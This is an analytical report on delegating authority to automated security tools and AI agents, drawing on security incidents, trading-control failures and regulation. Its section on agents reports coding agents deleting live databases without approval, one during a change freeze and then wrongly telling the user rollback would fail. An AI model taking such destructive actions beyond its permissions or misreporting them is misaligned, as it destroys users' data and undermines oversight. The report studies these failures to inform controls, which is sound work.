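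The figure is even higher for a broader question in Snyk's *The End of Human Speed Security*, where 50% of security leaders said AI was already taking actions "without direct human review". The question appears to cover AI used anywhere in the business, and Snyk, a software security company, acknowledges that some of this autonomy is only perceived. Seemplicity (2026), another security vendor, found that 88% of enterprises use AI in security but only 31% fully trust its recommendations on which problems to fix first.

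### What the surveys mean for the argument

Some companies that say they require approval probably don't require it for everything. Microsoft Defender's attack disruption feature is on by default and never waits for approval before disabling an account, so a customer could have it running and still honestly report that its AI needs approval. Respondents may also not think of antivirus software that quarantines files as AI.

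An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, claims that 86% of security professionals do not allow AI "to take even small remediation actions without human oversight". Darktrace's survey can't establish that, because companies had to choose a single level of authority even if they automate small actions and require approval for large ones.

Even so, the surveys are hard to reconcile with the claim that buyers in general set authority too high. That claim could be true only if many of the 83% who said their AI needs approval or only gives advice were wrong about their own software. The answers fit the opposite prediction better. In Kai's survey, 52% of security chiefs named lack of trust in automated decisions as the biggest barrier to more automation, and only 21% named budgets.

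But a low level of authority isn't necessarily too low, and none of these surveys measured the harm from delay or mistakes. A company can also grant too much authority in one area and too little in another, for example if it requires approval to isolate a laptop but has never noticed that its software can disable an administrator's account.

### What delay has cost

On 22 March 2023, an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. The ICO (2025), the UK's data protection regulator, found that an alert followed within ten minutes and some automatic action took place, but Capita didn't quarantine the device for 58 hours. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the attacker gained access to a domain administrator's account within four hours, then copied about a terabyte of data and deployed ransomware. The breach affected more than 6 million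 people, and Capita agreed to pay a £14 million penalty.

Capita aimed to isolate a device within one hour of such an alert. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, reports that Capita's security operations centre often had one analyst per shift and had been missing its targets for a significant period. The regulator believed that isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the later damage.

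Suppose only one in 1,000 real alerts of this kind leads to a £14 million loss when nobody responds. Delay then costs an average of £14,000 per real alert. Even at a precision of 0.80, with reviewers catching half the mistakes, the software should isolate the device without waiting for approval unless a mistake costs more than about £112,000. Taking one employee offline for a day costs far less. If Capita's software could have quarantined the device but needed a person's consent, the company had almost certainly delegated too little. More analysts would also have helped, since four hours is long enough for a person to respond.

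Ireland's public health service, the HSE, gave its antivirus software very little authority. The Irish Times reports that on 31 March 2021 the software detected two tools that ransomware groups often use, on the first workstation the attackers infected. The HSE had set the software to monitor mode, so it didn't block the tools. On 14 May, 44 days later, ransomware encrypted a large amount of the service's data.

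BLG (2022), a Canadian law firm, notes that one hospital and the Department of Health acted on alerts and stopped the ransomware, partly by forcing users to reset their passwords. People can therefore respond in time if somebody reads the alerts. It is also uncertain how much a block in March would have achieved, because the attackers could have returned with different tools.

Slow responses are common elsewhere too. In Kai's survey, 60% of organisations took more than a week to fix a critical flaw, although such delays can come from testing and staff shortages as well as from waiting for approval.

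### Security products that acted against harmless targets

Security software took countermeasures against something harmless in three Microsoft incidents since 2023, but not in the CrowdStrike outage. These cases became public because they affected many organisations at once, so they can't show how often software isolates the wrong laptop.

On 13 January 2023, a Microsoft Defender update caused a rule meant to stop malicious Office macros to delete legitimate files, mainly the shortcuts people use to open programs. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), Microsoft's account of the incident, reports that the error affected only customers who had turned the rule on in block mode. Those customers had chosen to give the rule that authority, presumably to stop attacks that arrive in documents. A corrected update stopped the deletions but didn't restore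 the shortcuts. Microsoft released a script that could recreate them for many of the affected programs, and was still updating its instructions ten days later.

Customers had less say in April 2025, when Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, wrongly flagged users at many organisations as having leaked credentials and locked them out. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) traced its writer's own lockout to a component Microsoft had added to his organisation's system no more than about a minute earlier. Microsoft's support team explained that the company had been logging some sign-in tokens by mistake, and that cancelling them had triggered false alerts. In TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), a spokesperson confirmed the false alerts.

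Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that even people who signed in without passwords lost access. Administrators could restore an account by marking the user as safe or resetting the password.

Some customers may have authorised these lockouts without foreseeing them. One user told TechRadar about an error code for a conditional access policy, which is a rule about who may sign in. Companies can set these policies to block high-risk users. A company that does so grants that authority based on the alerts it already knows about, but the vendor can later add a new source of alerts, and the software will act on those too.

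Microsoft's haste caused a different error in 2026. DigiCert issues digital certificates, which computers use to check whether websites and programs are genuine. After a security incident, it revoked 60 of them, and Microsoft quickly added a detection for malicious certificates to Defender. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the detection was too broad, so Defender flagged legitimate DigiCert root certificates, which computers use to verify many others, and removed them from some Windows machines. *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), written for DigiCert, says a corrected update should restore them automatically.

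Some organisations believed the alerts and rebuilt whole systems. They would probably have approved the removal of the certificates if Defender had asked, so an approval step would have been little use. Underhill advises companies to test updates before deploying them widely. Testing could have exposed the error on a few machines.

Attackers can also turn automated containment against the company that owns it, as Enriquez showed in the SANS paper *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (May 2026).

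### A quick reversal and a slow recovery

On 19 May 2026, an automated action by Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the action affected many accounts and Google gave customers no warning. Railway regained access to its account at 22:29, ten minutes after identifying the cause, but its service was disrupted for about eight hours.

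Lifting the suspension didn't restart Railway's disks, servers and networking, which had to recover separately. The outage had also spread to Railway's machines outside Google Cloud, because they relied on a system inside it to find out where to send traffic. Once their saved copies of that information expired, customers' programs were still running but nobody could reach them. GitHub, where developers store code, then limited Railway's requests because so many arrived at once, which temporarily blocked logins and new builds.

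InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway had 3 million users and that Google hadn't publicly explained the suspension. Railway and its users bore the losses from a suspension that Google had the authority to impose. Railway accepted responsibility for a design that let one supplier's action take down its whole platform.

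A buyer who judged this action only by how quickly someone could cancel it would have considered it mild. The time needed to restore the service is a better measure of reversibility, but a company may not know what it is until it has tried.

### AI agents with too much access

A coding agent that finds a fault and tries to repair it is detecting an event and acting on it, like a security response system, although vendors don't sell it as one.

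In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent had no authority to delete the database, because its instructions required human approval before it proceeded, but it was still able to do so.

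Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him a rollback wouldn't work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. The separation is a hard limit because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

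Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how a coding agent deleted live data in April 2026 at his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials in a test system and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token for managing web addresses, and he says he didn't know it could also delete live data at Railway, which hosted the company's systems. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the backups on the same volume.

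The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the rest from payments, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also began delaying deletions made through software commands by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made through its website.

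The best-known dispute over an agent's permissions concerns Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that shows customers their cloud costs. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

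Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon denied that this one affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

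Even if Amazon's explanation is correct, authority is still a problem, because a misconfigured role can give an agent permissions that nobody meant to grant. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that it considered the earlier safeguards too weak.

None of the three deletions was urgent. Waiting an hour for approval would have done almost no harm, while a mistake could destroy months of work. At Capita, waiting was very expensive, and quarantining one employee's device would have been easy to undo. Human approval was therefore much more useful for the agents' deletions than for Capita's quarantine.

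### Whether buyers' incentives caused the errors

| Incident | Where the access came from | Evidence of a buyer's incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted shortcuts | Customers that chose block mode | None beyond wanting protection |
| Entra lockouts | Microsoft's new component, and perhaps customers' sign-in rules | None |
| Removed certificates | Defender's ability to remove malware automatically | None; Microsoft was hurrying to protect customers |
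| Railway's suspension | Google's control of its own platform | None; Google gave no public reason |
| Replit deletion | A platform that let a development agent reach live data | None; the user was experimenting |
| PocketOS deletion | A token with permissions its owner didn't know about | The founder says he relied on vendors' safety claims |
| Kiro interruption | An engineer's unusually broad permissions | Inferred from Amazon's target for AI use |

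Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked adoption, according to the Financial Times. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company also sells access to Kiro for a monthly fee. Managers with such a target have a reason to remove approval steps, which make the tool less convenient. But a developer can meet the target while approving every action, and none of the reports connects the target to this engineer's permissions.

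The PocketOS case comes closer to showing that a vendor's claims led a buyer to take a risk. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop an agent from damaging live systems. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) notes that Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers. But Crane wrote as an aggrieved customer who had already contacted lawyers, and he says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. He had unknowingly given the agent more access than he was willing to give it.

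In at least four of the seven incidents, a vendor's or provider's design supplied some of the access that caused the damage. This is some evidence that sellers set authority too high. No case documents a buyer who knew what the software could do and removed approval requirements to save money or meet a deadline.

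## Kill switches and order limits in algorithmic trading

Trading software can send more than a thousand orders a second, too many for anyone to approve one at a time. Securities regulators therefore rely on kill switches, which stop a system at once, and on hard limits, which separate software enforces so that the trading system cannot exceed them. The US made limits compulsory for brokers in 2011. Just over a year later, a software fault at Knight Capital, which lacked some of the required limits, cost the firm more than \$460 million.

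### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without human approval. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an old function in SMARS called Power Peg.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function had relied on a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. If activated after that, the function would keep sending orders for shares the customer had already bought or sold.

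In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks the work |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system emails staff about an error it calls "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these emails before the market opens |
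| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Customer orders carrying the marker reach the eighth server and activate Power Peg |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while SMARS keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then run Power Peg too |

From 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with \$3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another \$3.15 billion short, meaning it didn't own the shares it sold. It lost an average of more than \$10 million a minute during the trading.

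Knight hadn't designed the 97 emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the failure by monitoring these messages or by having a second technician check the installation.

### A limit that stopped nothing

Knight had set a \$2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating. Knight's final positions came to about \$6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders because Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent them.

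Staff instead relied on a program that displayed positions after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where these came from because the account held positions from several sources. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

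Knight knew how to connect a limit to trading, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly \$7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

A firm that overlooks a risk can delegate too much authority even if it would bear almost all of the loss, so the harm that others bear may not fully explain why buyers over-delegate. Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%, which gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. But Knight lost \$460 million itself, and it had still given SMARS authority without an effective limit. It had never considered in its compliance reviews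 what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

### Whether Knight was in a hurry

The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, 29 days before it opened, and Knight began installing its code five days before the opening. Knight had a commercial reason to be ready on time, because a late start would have kept its customers out of the programme.

The SEC didn't find that Knight had rushed. The approval date also doesn't show when Knight started writing the code, and installing it in stages was a sensible precaution. Several of the faults were much older than the programme. Power Peg had been unused for nine years, and the group responsible for SMARS had no written procedures for installing code, although other groups at Knight did. A tight deadline might explain why a technician missed a server, but not why the firm had no automatic limit on its total exposure.

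### Four ways to stop a trading system

Limits and kill switches work at different points, and a firm may have one without the others.

| Control | How it works | What it could have done at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Limit checked before each order | Software rejects an order that is too large, too far from the market price or a duplicate | A size limit would probably have let the orders through, but a check for duplicates might have caught them |
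| Automatic halt on cumulative exposure | Software refuses new orders once total positions, losses or repetitions reach a threshold | Stopped the trading soon after it began |
| The firm's own kill switch | A person or a preset condition cancels waiting orders and stops new ones | Stopped the trading once staff decided to use it |
| Control held by an exchange or broker | Another company rejects the firm's orders or cuts off its access | Stopped the orders sent to that exchange |

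A limit on order size would have done little because Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares each. Knight checked prices, but not for orders that arrived before the market opened, and these 212 orders did.

A limit on cumulative exposure would have worked much better. At the average rate Knight's positions grew, they would have passed \$2 million in about a second. A limit that low might have interrupted normal business, but even one of \$100 million would have stopped SMARS within a minute. Nobody could have diagnosed the fault that quickly, so the halt would have had to be automatic.

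A control outside the firm is useful when the firm's own controls fail or its staff don't react. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second, and to have their own pre-trade controls and ways to manage volatility. But a venue sees only the orders that reach it, so a firm trading on several venues could stay within the limits at each one while building up a dangerous total.

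### What US and European rules require

The US rule is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), often called the market access rule. The main European rule is RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU.

| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single orders | Reject orders beyond "appropriate" price or size limits, and apparent duplicates | Set price limits and a maximum value and volume for each order |
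| Total exposure | Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds | Block orders that could breach the firm's own risk thresholds |
| Repetition | Limits may apply to orders "over a short period of time" | Disable the system after a preset number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts it |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
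| Certification | The chief executive certifies compliance every year | The risk function writes an annual report, which senior management approves |

Both rules also specify who controls the limits. Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to keep its financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", even when a customer's software generates the orders. RTS 6 requires a broker that gives clients direct access to a market to pass their orders through its own limits, which only the broker may change. A client that wants to trade more therefore can't raise its own limit. In security, the customer usually sets the limits on its response software, or accepts the ones the vendor has chosen.

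RTS 6 lets a firm submit an order that its limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorise it, so a trader can't override a limit alone.

A firm that buys trading software remains fully responsible for it under RTS 6. US brokers may also use other companies' risk tools, but JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* explains that they must keep exclusive control and can't rely only on the supplier's assurances. Some brokers haven't met this standard. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms used vendors' controls without understanding them or checking them properly. FINRA's *Market Access* adds that some firms let a trading venue set their limits and weren't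 sure what those limits were.

The problem extends beyond order limits. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that relied on outside software to price bonds without understanding how it did so. These findings support the premise that buyers often can't judge the systems they buy, even where regulators require them to.

### What an annual certificate is worth

Knight's chief executive signed the required certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls did comply. The SEC found that the omission was an accidental drafting error that the chief executive hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements and believed Knight was complying.

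Correcting the certificate's wording wouldn't have connected the \$2 million limit to SMARS. The reviews behind the certificate mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked as intended, so they couldn't reveal a missing one. A better review would have started with a possible failure, such as a router that never stops sending orders, and worked out what would stop it.

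The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay \$12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's trading loss, so the loss was a far stronger financial reason to improve the controls.

### Citigroup's \$444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday more than four years after RTS 6 began to apply, a trader at Citigroup's London business tried to sell \$58 million of European shares as a hedge. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader mistakenly entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about \$7,684, so the resulting basket of orders was worth \$444 billion.

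A failed data feed helped hide the mistake. The system had no price for the index and used −1 instead, so the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of \$58 million.

At 8:56 a.m. the system displayed 711 warnings in one box, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA, the UK regulator responsible for the safety of banks and large investment firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of these were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed together without reading them all. The missing data had also disabled the check on the basket's total value, so the system displayed only a message that it couldn't find the value, instead of the warning that should have appeared. A final box then showed the correct remaining total of about \$196 billion, and the trader clicked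 "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | \$444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | \$248 billion |
| The trading algorithm's system didn't accept them | 7 | \$7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | \$163 billion |
| They remained free to trade | 42 | \$24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, Citigroup had sold \$1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount but only 0.3% of the amount entered. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost \$48 million.

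The hard blocks limited the damage, but Citigroup also sold so little partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. If the trader had chosen to sell immediately, far more sales could have passed the same limits before anyone noticed.

### Why the limits only partly worked

The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was \$4 billion, but the bank had never introduced it in London. The London desk did have a hard block of \$2 billion on each order within a basket, but that was far too high to be useful. Citigroup added the basket-level block in London 11 days after the error, so technical difficulty probably explains little of the nearly nine-year delay.

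Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and didn't review it again until after the error. The change may have been reasonable at the time, but a temporary increase in a system's authority can become permanent if nobody sets a date for reviewing it.

The monitoring staff didn't stop the orders either. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. While the market fell, the covering team called other trading desks and checked the news to find the cause. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team's email about the incident arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

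The FCA fined Citigroup about £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after discounts for settling early. The PRA considered the failings especially serious because it had repeatedly raised concerns about the firm's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its internal reviews identified during that time, but had not added a limit on baskets.

The dismissed warnings resemble the routine approvals that users give coding agents. Another problem was that Citigroup asked the person who had made the mistake to confirm the order, and that person already believed it was correct. A second person might have questioned an order to sell \$196 billion of shares.

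ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) sets much stricter expectations for hard blocks. A trader shouldn't be able to override one, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. Traders also shouldn't be able to avoid a block by splitting an order into smaller ones. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require some effort, such as re-entering the order. The Citigroup trader might have noticed the mistake while retyping the amount. The briefing isn't binding, but national regulators can use it when they inspect firms.

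### The case against detailed rules

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) tried to write more detailed requirements. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have required trading firms, their brokers and exchanges to run specified controls, including order limits and systems for cancelling orders. It would also have made some trading firms register with the CFTC and keep their source code available for inspection.

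Trading firms strongly opposed access to their source code, which they regard as their most valuable secret. They also objected to the cost of running similar controls at several points. The CFTC reduced the overlap in a revised proposal in 2016, then withdrew the whole proposal in 2020. It instead adopted three short principles that require exchanges to have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to report significant disruptions promptly.

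The best argument for this approach is that technology changes faster than regulations. A detailed list can also encourage firms to install everything on it and nothing more. Citigroup had a maximum order value, one of the controls RTS 6 lists, but had set it at \$2 billion. A regulator can hardly choose the right number for every firm, market and type of order.

General principles have a similar weakness, because firms can interpret them in their own favor. Rule 15c3-5 requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and Knight's compliance staff concluded that theirs were. Neither case shows that one style of rule works better. In both cases, a regulator could have found the problem by asking the firm to demonstrate what would stop a very large erroneous order.

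### Why people hesitate to stop a system

A kill switch works only if someone uses it in time. At Citigroup, the trader took about 11 minutes to notice the error and another three and a half to cancel the orders, which required several attempts. At Knight, senior staff saw the positions growing almost immediately, but the firm stayed connected for 45 minutes. The SEC gives no explanation for why nobody disconnected SMARS sooner, other than the lack of guidance.

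Stopping costs a broker money because it can't serve its customers while disconnected, and they may send their orders to a competitor. Suppose an unnecessary halt costs \$1 million, while a real fault costs \$10 million a minute, roughly Knight's rate of loss. If staff take another five minutes to be sure, a real fault will cost \$50 million more. They should therefore stop at once if they think the chance of a real fault is above about 2%.

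Fear of blame can make the person at the switch wait longer than that, just as it can make executives wary of automatic containment. If that person weighs the harm of an unnecessary halt ten times as heavily as the firm does, they won't act until a fault seems about 17% likely, and they may not be that sure in the first confusing minutes of a failure.

Open positions are a third reason, since a kill switch can't undo completed trades. Stopping after one of two paired trades can leave a firm exposed to price changes that the other would have offset. Citigroup had a similar exposure in May 2018, when it tried to buy and sell the same shares for a client at the same price. An exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split the purchase and sent part of it again but didn't notice the rejected sale in time, and the firm lost \$2.7 million.

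RTS 6 deals with some of these problems in advance. It requires a firm to have a policy for using its kill switch, a plan for the positions that remain, and a way to shut down without disrupting the market. The firm must also test its controls every year at twice its recent peak volume of messages and trades. ESMA explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any part of them. The option to withdraw only some orders makes the decision easier, because staff can halt a suspect program without closing the whole business.

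The requirement to disable a system after too many repetitions goes further. The software stops by itself and a designated person must decide whether to restart it, so nobody has to take responsibility for halting a profitable system on incomplete evidence. If the limit is too low, however, staff will have to restart the system often and may start doing so out of habit.

### Whether the controls have reduced failures

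Regulators have better evidence that firms have installed these controls than that the controls have made failures less frequent. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many firms placed the controls on an internal server, so orders that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. The FCA also found that firms' annual self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018.

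Firms that used other companies' algorithms did worse in some respects. They relied on their vendors' simulation tests, and some had a poor technical understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. The FCA asked two of the ten firms to formally attest that they would make improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

ESMA's 2024 review of EU firms produced similar results. Most firms had made pre-trade controls part of their trading and risk management, but their practices varied widely and weren't always robust. ESMA aimed to assess compliance and identify where firms needed guidance, so the review doesn't compare failure rates before and after the rules.

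Such an effect would be hard to measure because disasters on Knight's scale are rare, firms have no reason to announce that a limit rejected a mistaken order, and markets have changed in many other ways since 2012. Comparing Knight's \$460 million loss with Citigroup's \$48 million loss would be misleading, because a software fault caused the first and a typing error caused the second.

The strongest evidence comes from following individual orders. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped \$248 billion of orders that the trader was trying to send, and the FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's value would have stopped the rest. This is good evidence that a well-placed limit can stop a particular kind of error, but it doesn't show how often firms set their limits well.

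### What network defence can borrow

The most useful lesson from Knight for a security team is that a limit has to be able to stop the software. If a company tells its response system to isolate no more than three servers, but only a dashboard counts them, its staff may watch the count pass three just as Knight's staff watched the firm's positions grow. Separate software should block the fourth isolation. The lesson from Citigroup is that the company should also check the limit on every site and review any temporary increase.

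ESMA also expects a trading firm to be able to suspend outsourced algorithms without the provider's "consent or intervention". A security buyer could reasonably ask for the same ability. Microsoft's customers have to open a support case to turn off attack disruption. Being able to turn off a response system immediately would be especially useful during a run of mistaken isolations.

Order limits are harder to transfer to autonomous response systems. A trading firm can add up its exposure in dollars, whether it holds one stock or a thousand. Containment has no common unit of harm, since isolating 30 laptops may be less disruptive than isolating one DNS server. A company could instead assign points to each machine, such as 1 for a laptop, 20 for an ordinary server and 500 for a DNS server, and let the software use, say, 30 points an hour. The software could then isolate 30 laptops, or one server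 and ten laptops, but never the DNS server. The points would be rough estimates, and someone would have to update them as the company's systems changed.

Orders also pass through a gateway to reach an exchange, which gives a firm an obvious place to check them. A response system may send commands to a firewall, a user directory, a cloud provider and thousands of machines. If several products can each isolate servers, a separate limit on each won't cap the total. The company could route all the commands through one checkpoint, but that would add a point of failure and a valuable target for attackers.

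A large number is also weaker evidence of a mistake in autonomous response than in trading. An order to sell \$444 billion of shares is almost certainly a mistake, but forty isolations in an hour might be either a mistake or the right response to a fast attack. In the ransomware case Heinemeyer describes, at least 40 devices encrypted files, so a limit of 30 isolations would have left at least ten of them connected. An attacker who knew about the limit could also use it up with false alarms before starting the real attack.

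Stopping is also usually safer in trading than in network defence. A trading firm that stops sending orders may lose revenue and still have positions to manage, but it no longer adds to them. A company that switches off its response software leaves its network exposed. Reversing the software's earlier actions could be worse, because some of the machines it isolated may be infected. A kill switch for network defence should therefore block new actions but leave those machines isolated until someone has checked them.

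For the same reason, reaching a limit shouldn't always end containment. The software could ask for approval before isolating more machines and continue with narrower measures, such as blocking single connections. This only works if someone is available to answer. Trading firms must monitor their algorithms whenever the algorithms are sending orders, but many companies have nobody watching their networks at 3 a.m. Such a company could let the software keep isolating laptops after it reaches the limit, but have it page an engineer before isolating another server.

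## What regulators have required

Securities regulators require trading firms to put hard limits on their software. Companies that let software isolate their servers face much weaker rules, because most official measures on delegated authority are voluntary, don't apply yet, or exclude security products.

Regulators can limit delegation by capping a system's authority, requiring that a person be able to intervene, requiring records and testing, or making someone liable for harm. The European Union's AI Act (2024), a general law on AI, mainly requires human oversight and records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five national cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK give advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Singapore has a voluntary framework for AI agents, the EU has extended product liability to software, and members of the US Congress have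 drafted a bill, the SAFE AI Act.

| Measure | Main effect | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach network response software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agencies' guidance | Caps authority and calls for approval of high-impact actions | Nobody; it addresses vendors and buyers | Voluntary | Yes, if the software relies on a language model |
| Singapore's framework | Calls for approval at set checkpoints | Nobody; it addresses organisations that use agents | Voluntary | Yes, if the software is an AI agent |
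| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to intervene | Vendor | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Rarely |
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system must keep automatic logs | Vendor | Same as Article 14 | Rarely |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent staff must oversee the system | Buyer | Same as Article 14 | Rarely |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff must get support in learning about AI | Vendor and buyer | In force | Yes, if the software counts as AI |
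| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers pay for harm from defective software | Vendor | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Yes, but only for harm to individuals |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers pay for models' unintended actions against third parties | AI developer | Not law | Possibly |

### What the AI Act asks of vendors and buyers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse what it does, and interrupt it with a "stop" button.

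Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require human approval before each action. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other high-risk systems could therefore act immediately, subject to a human veto, or could act alone within set limits. Microsoft's attack disruption feature never waits for approval. Even if Article 14 applied to it, Microsoft could argue that the feature complies because staff can undo its actions and exempt machines in advance.

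Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a company that buys and uses a high-risk system to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The company must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and stop using the system if it presents a serious enough risk. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

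The staffing duty in Article 26 is directly relevant to the worry that companies will close their night shifts and let software act unsupervised, but the article doesn't specify that an overseer must be on duty whenever the system acts. A company whose only trained overseer is off duty at night might comply, although a regulator could reasonably doubt that such oversight is effective.

### When the duties begin

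These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Some products will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Security vendors change their products constantly, and it isn't clear whether switching a default from requiring approval to full automation would count as a significant design change. For example, Microsoft's change of default in 2020 greatly increased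 its software's authority, but customers could already choose the new setting.

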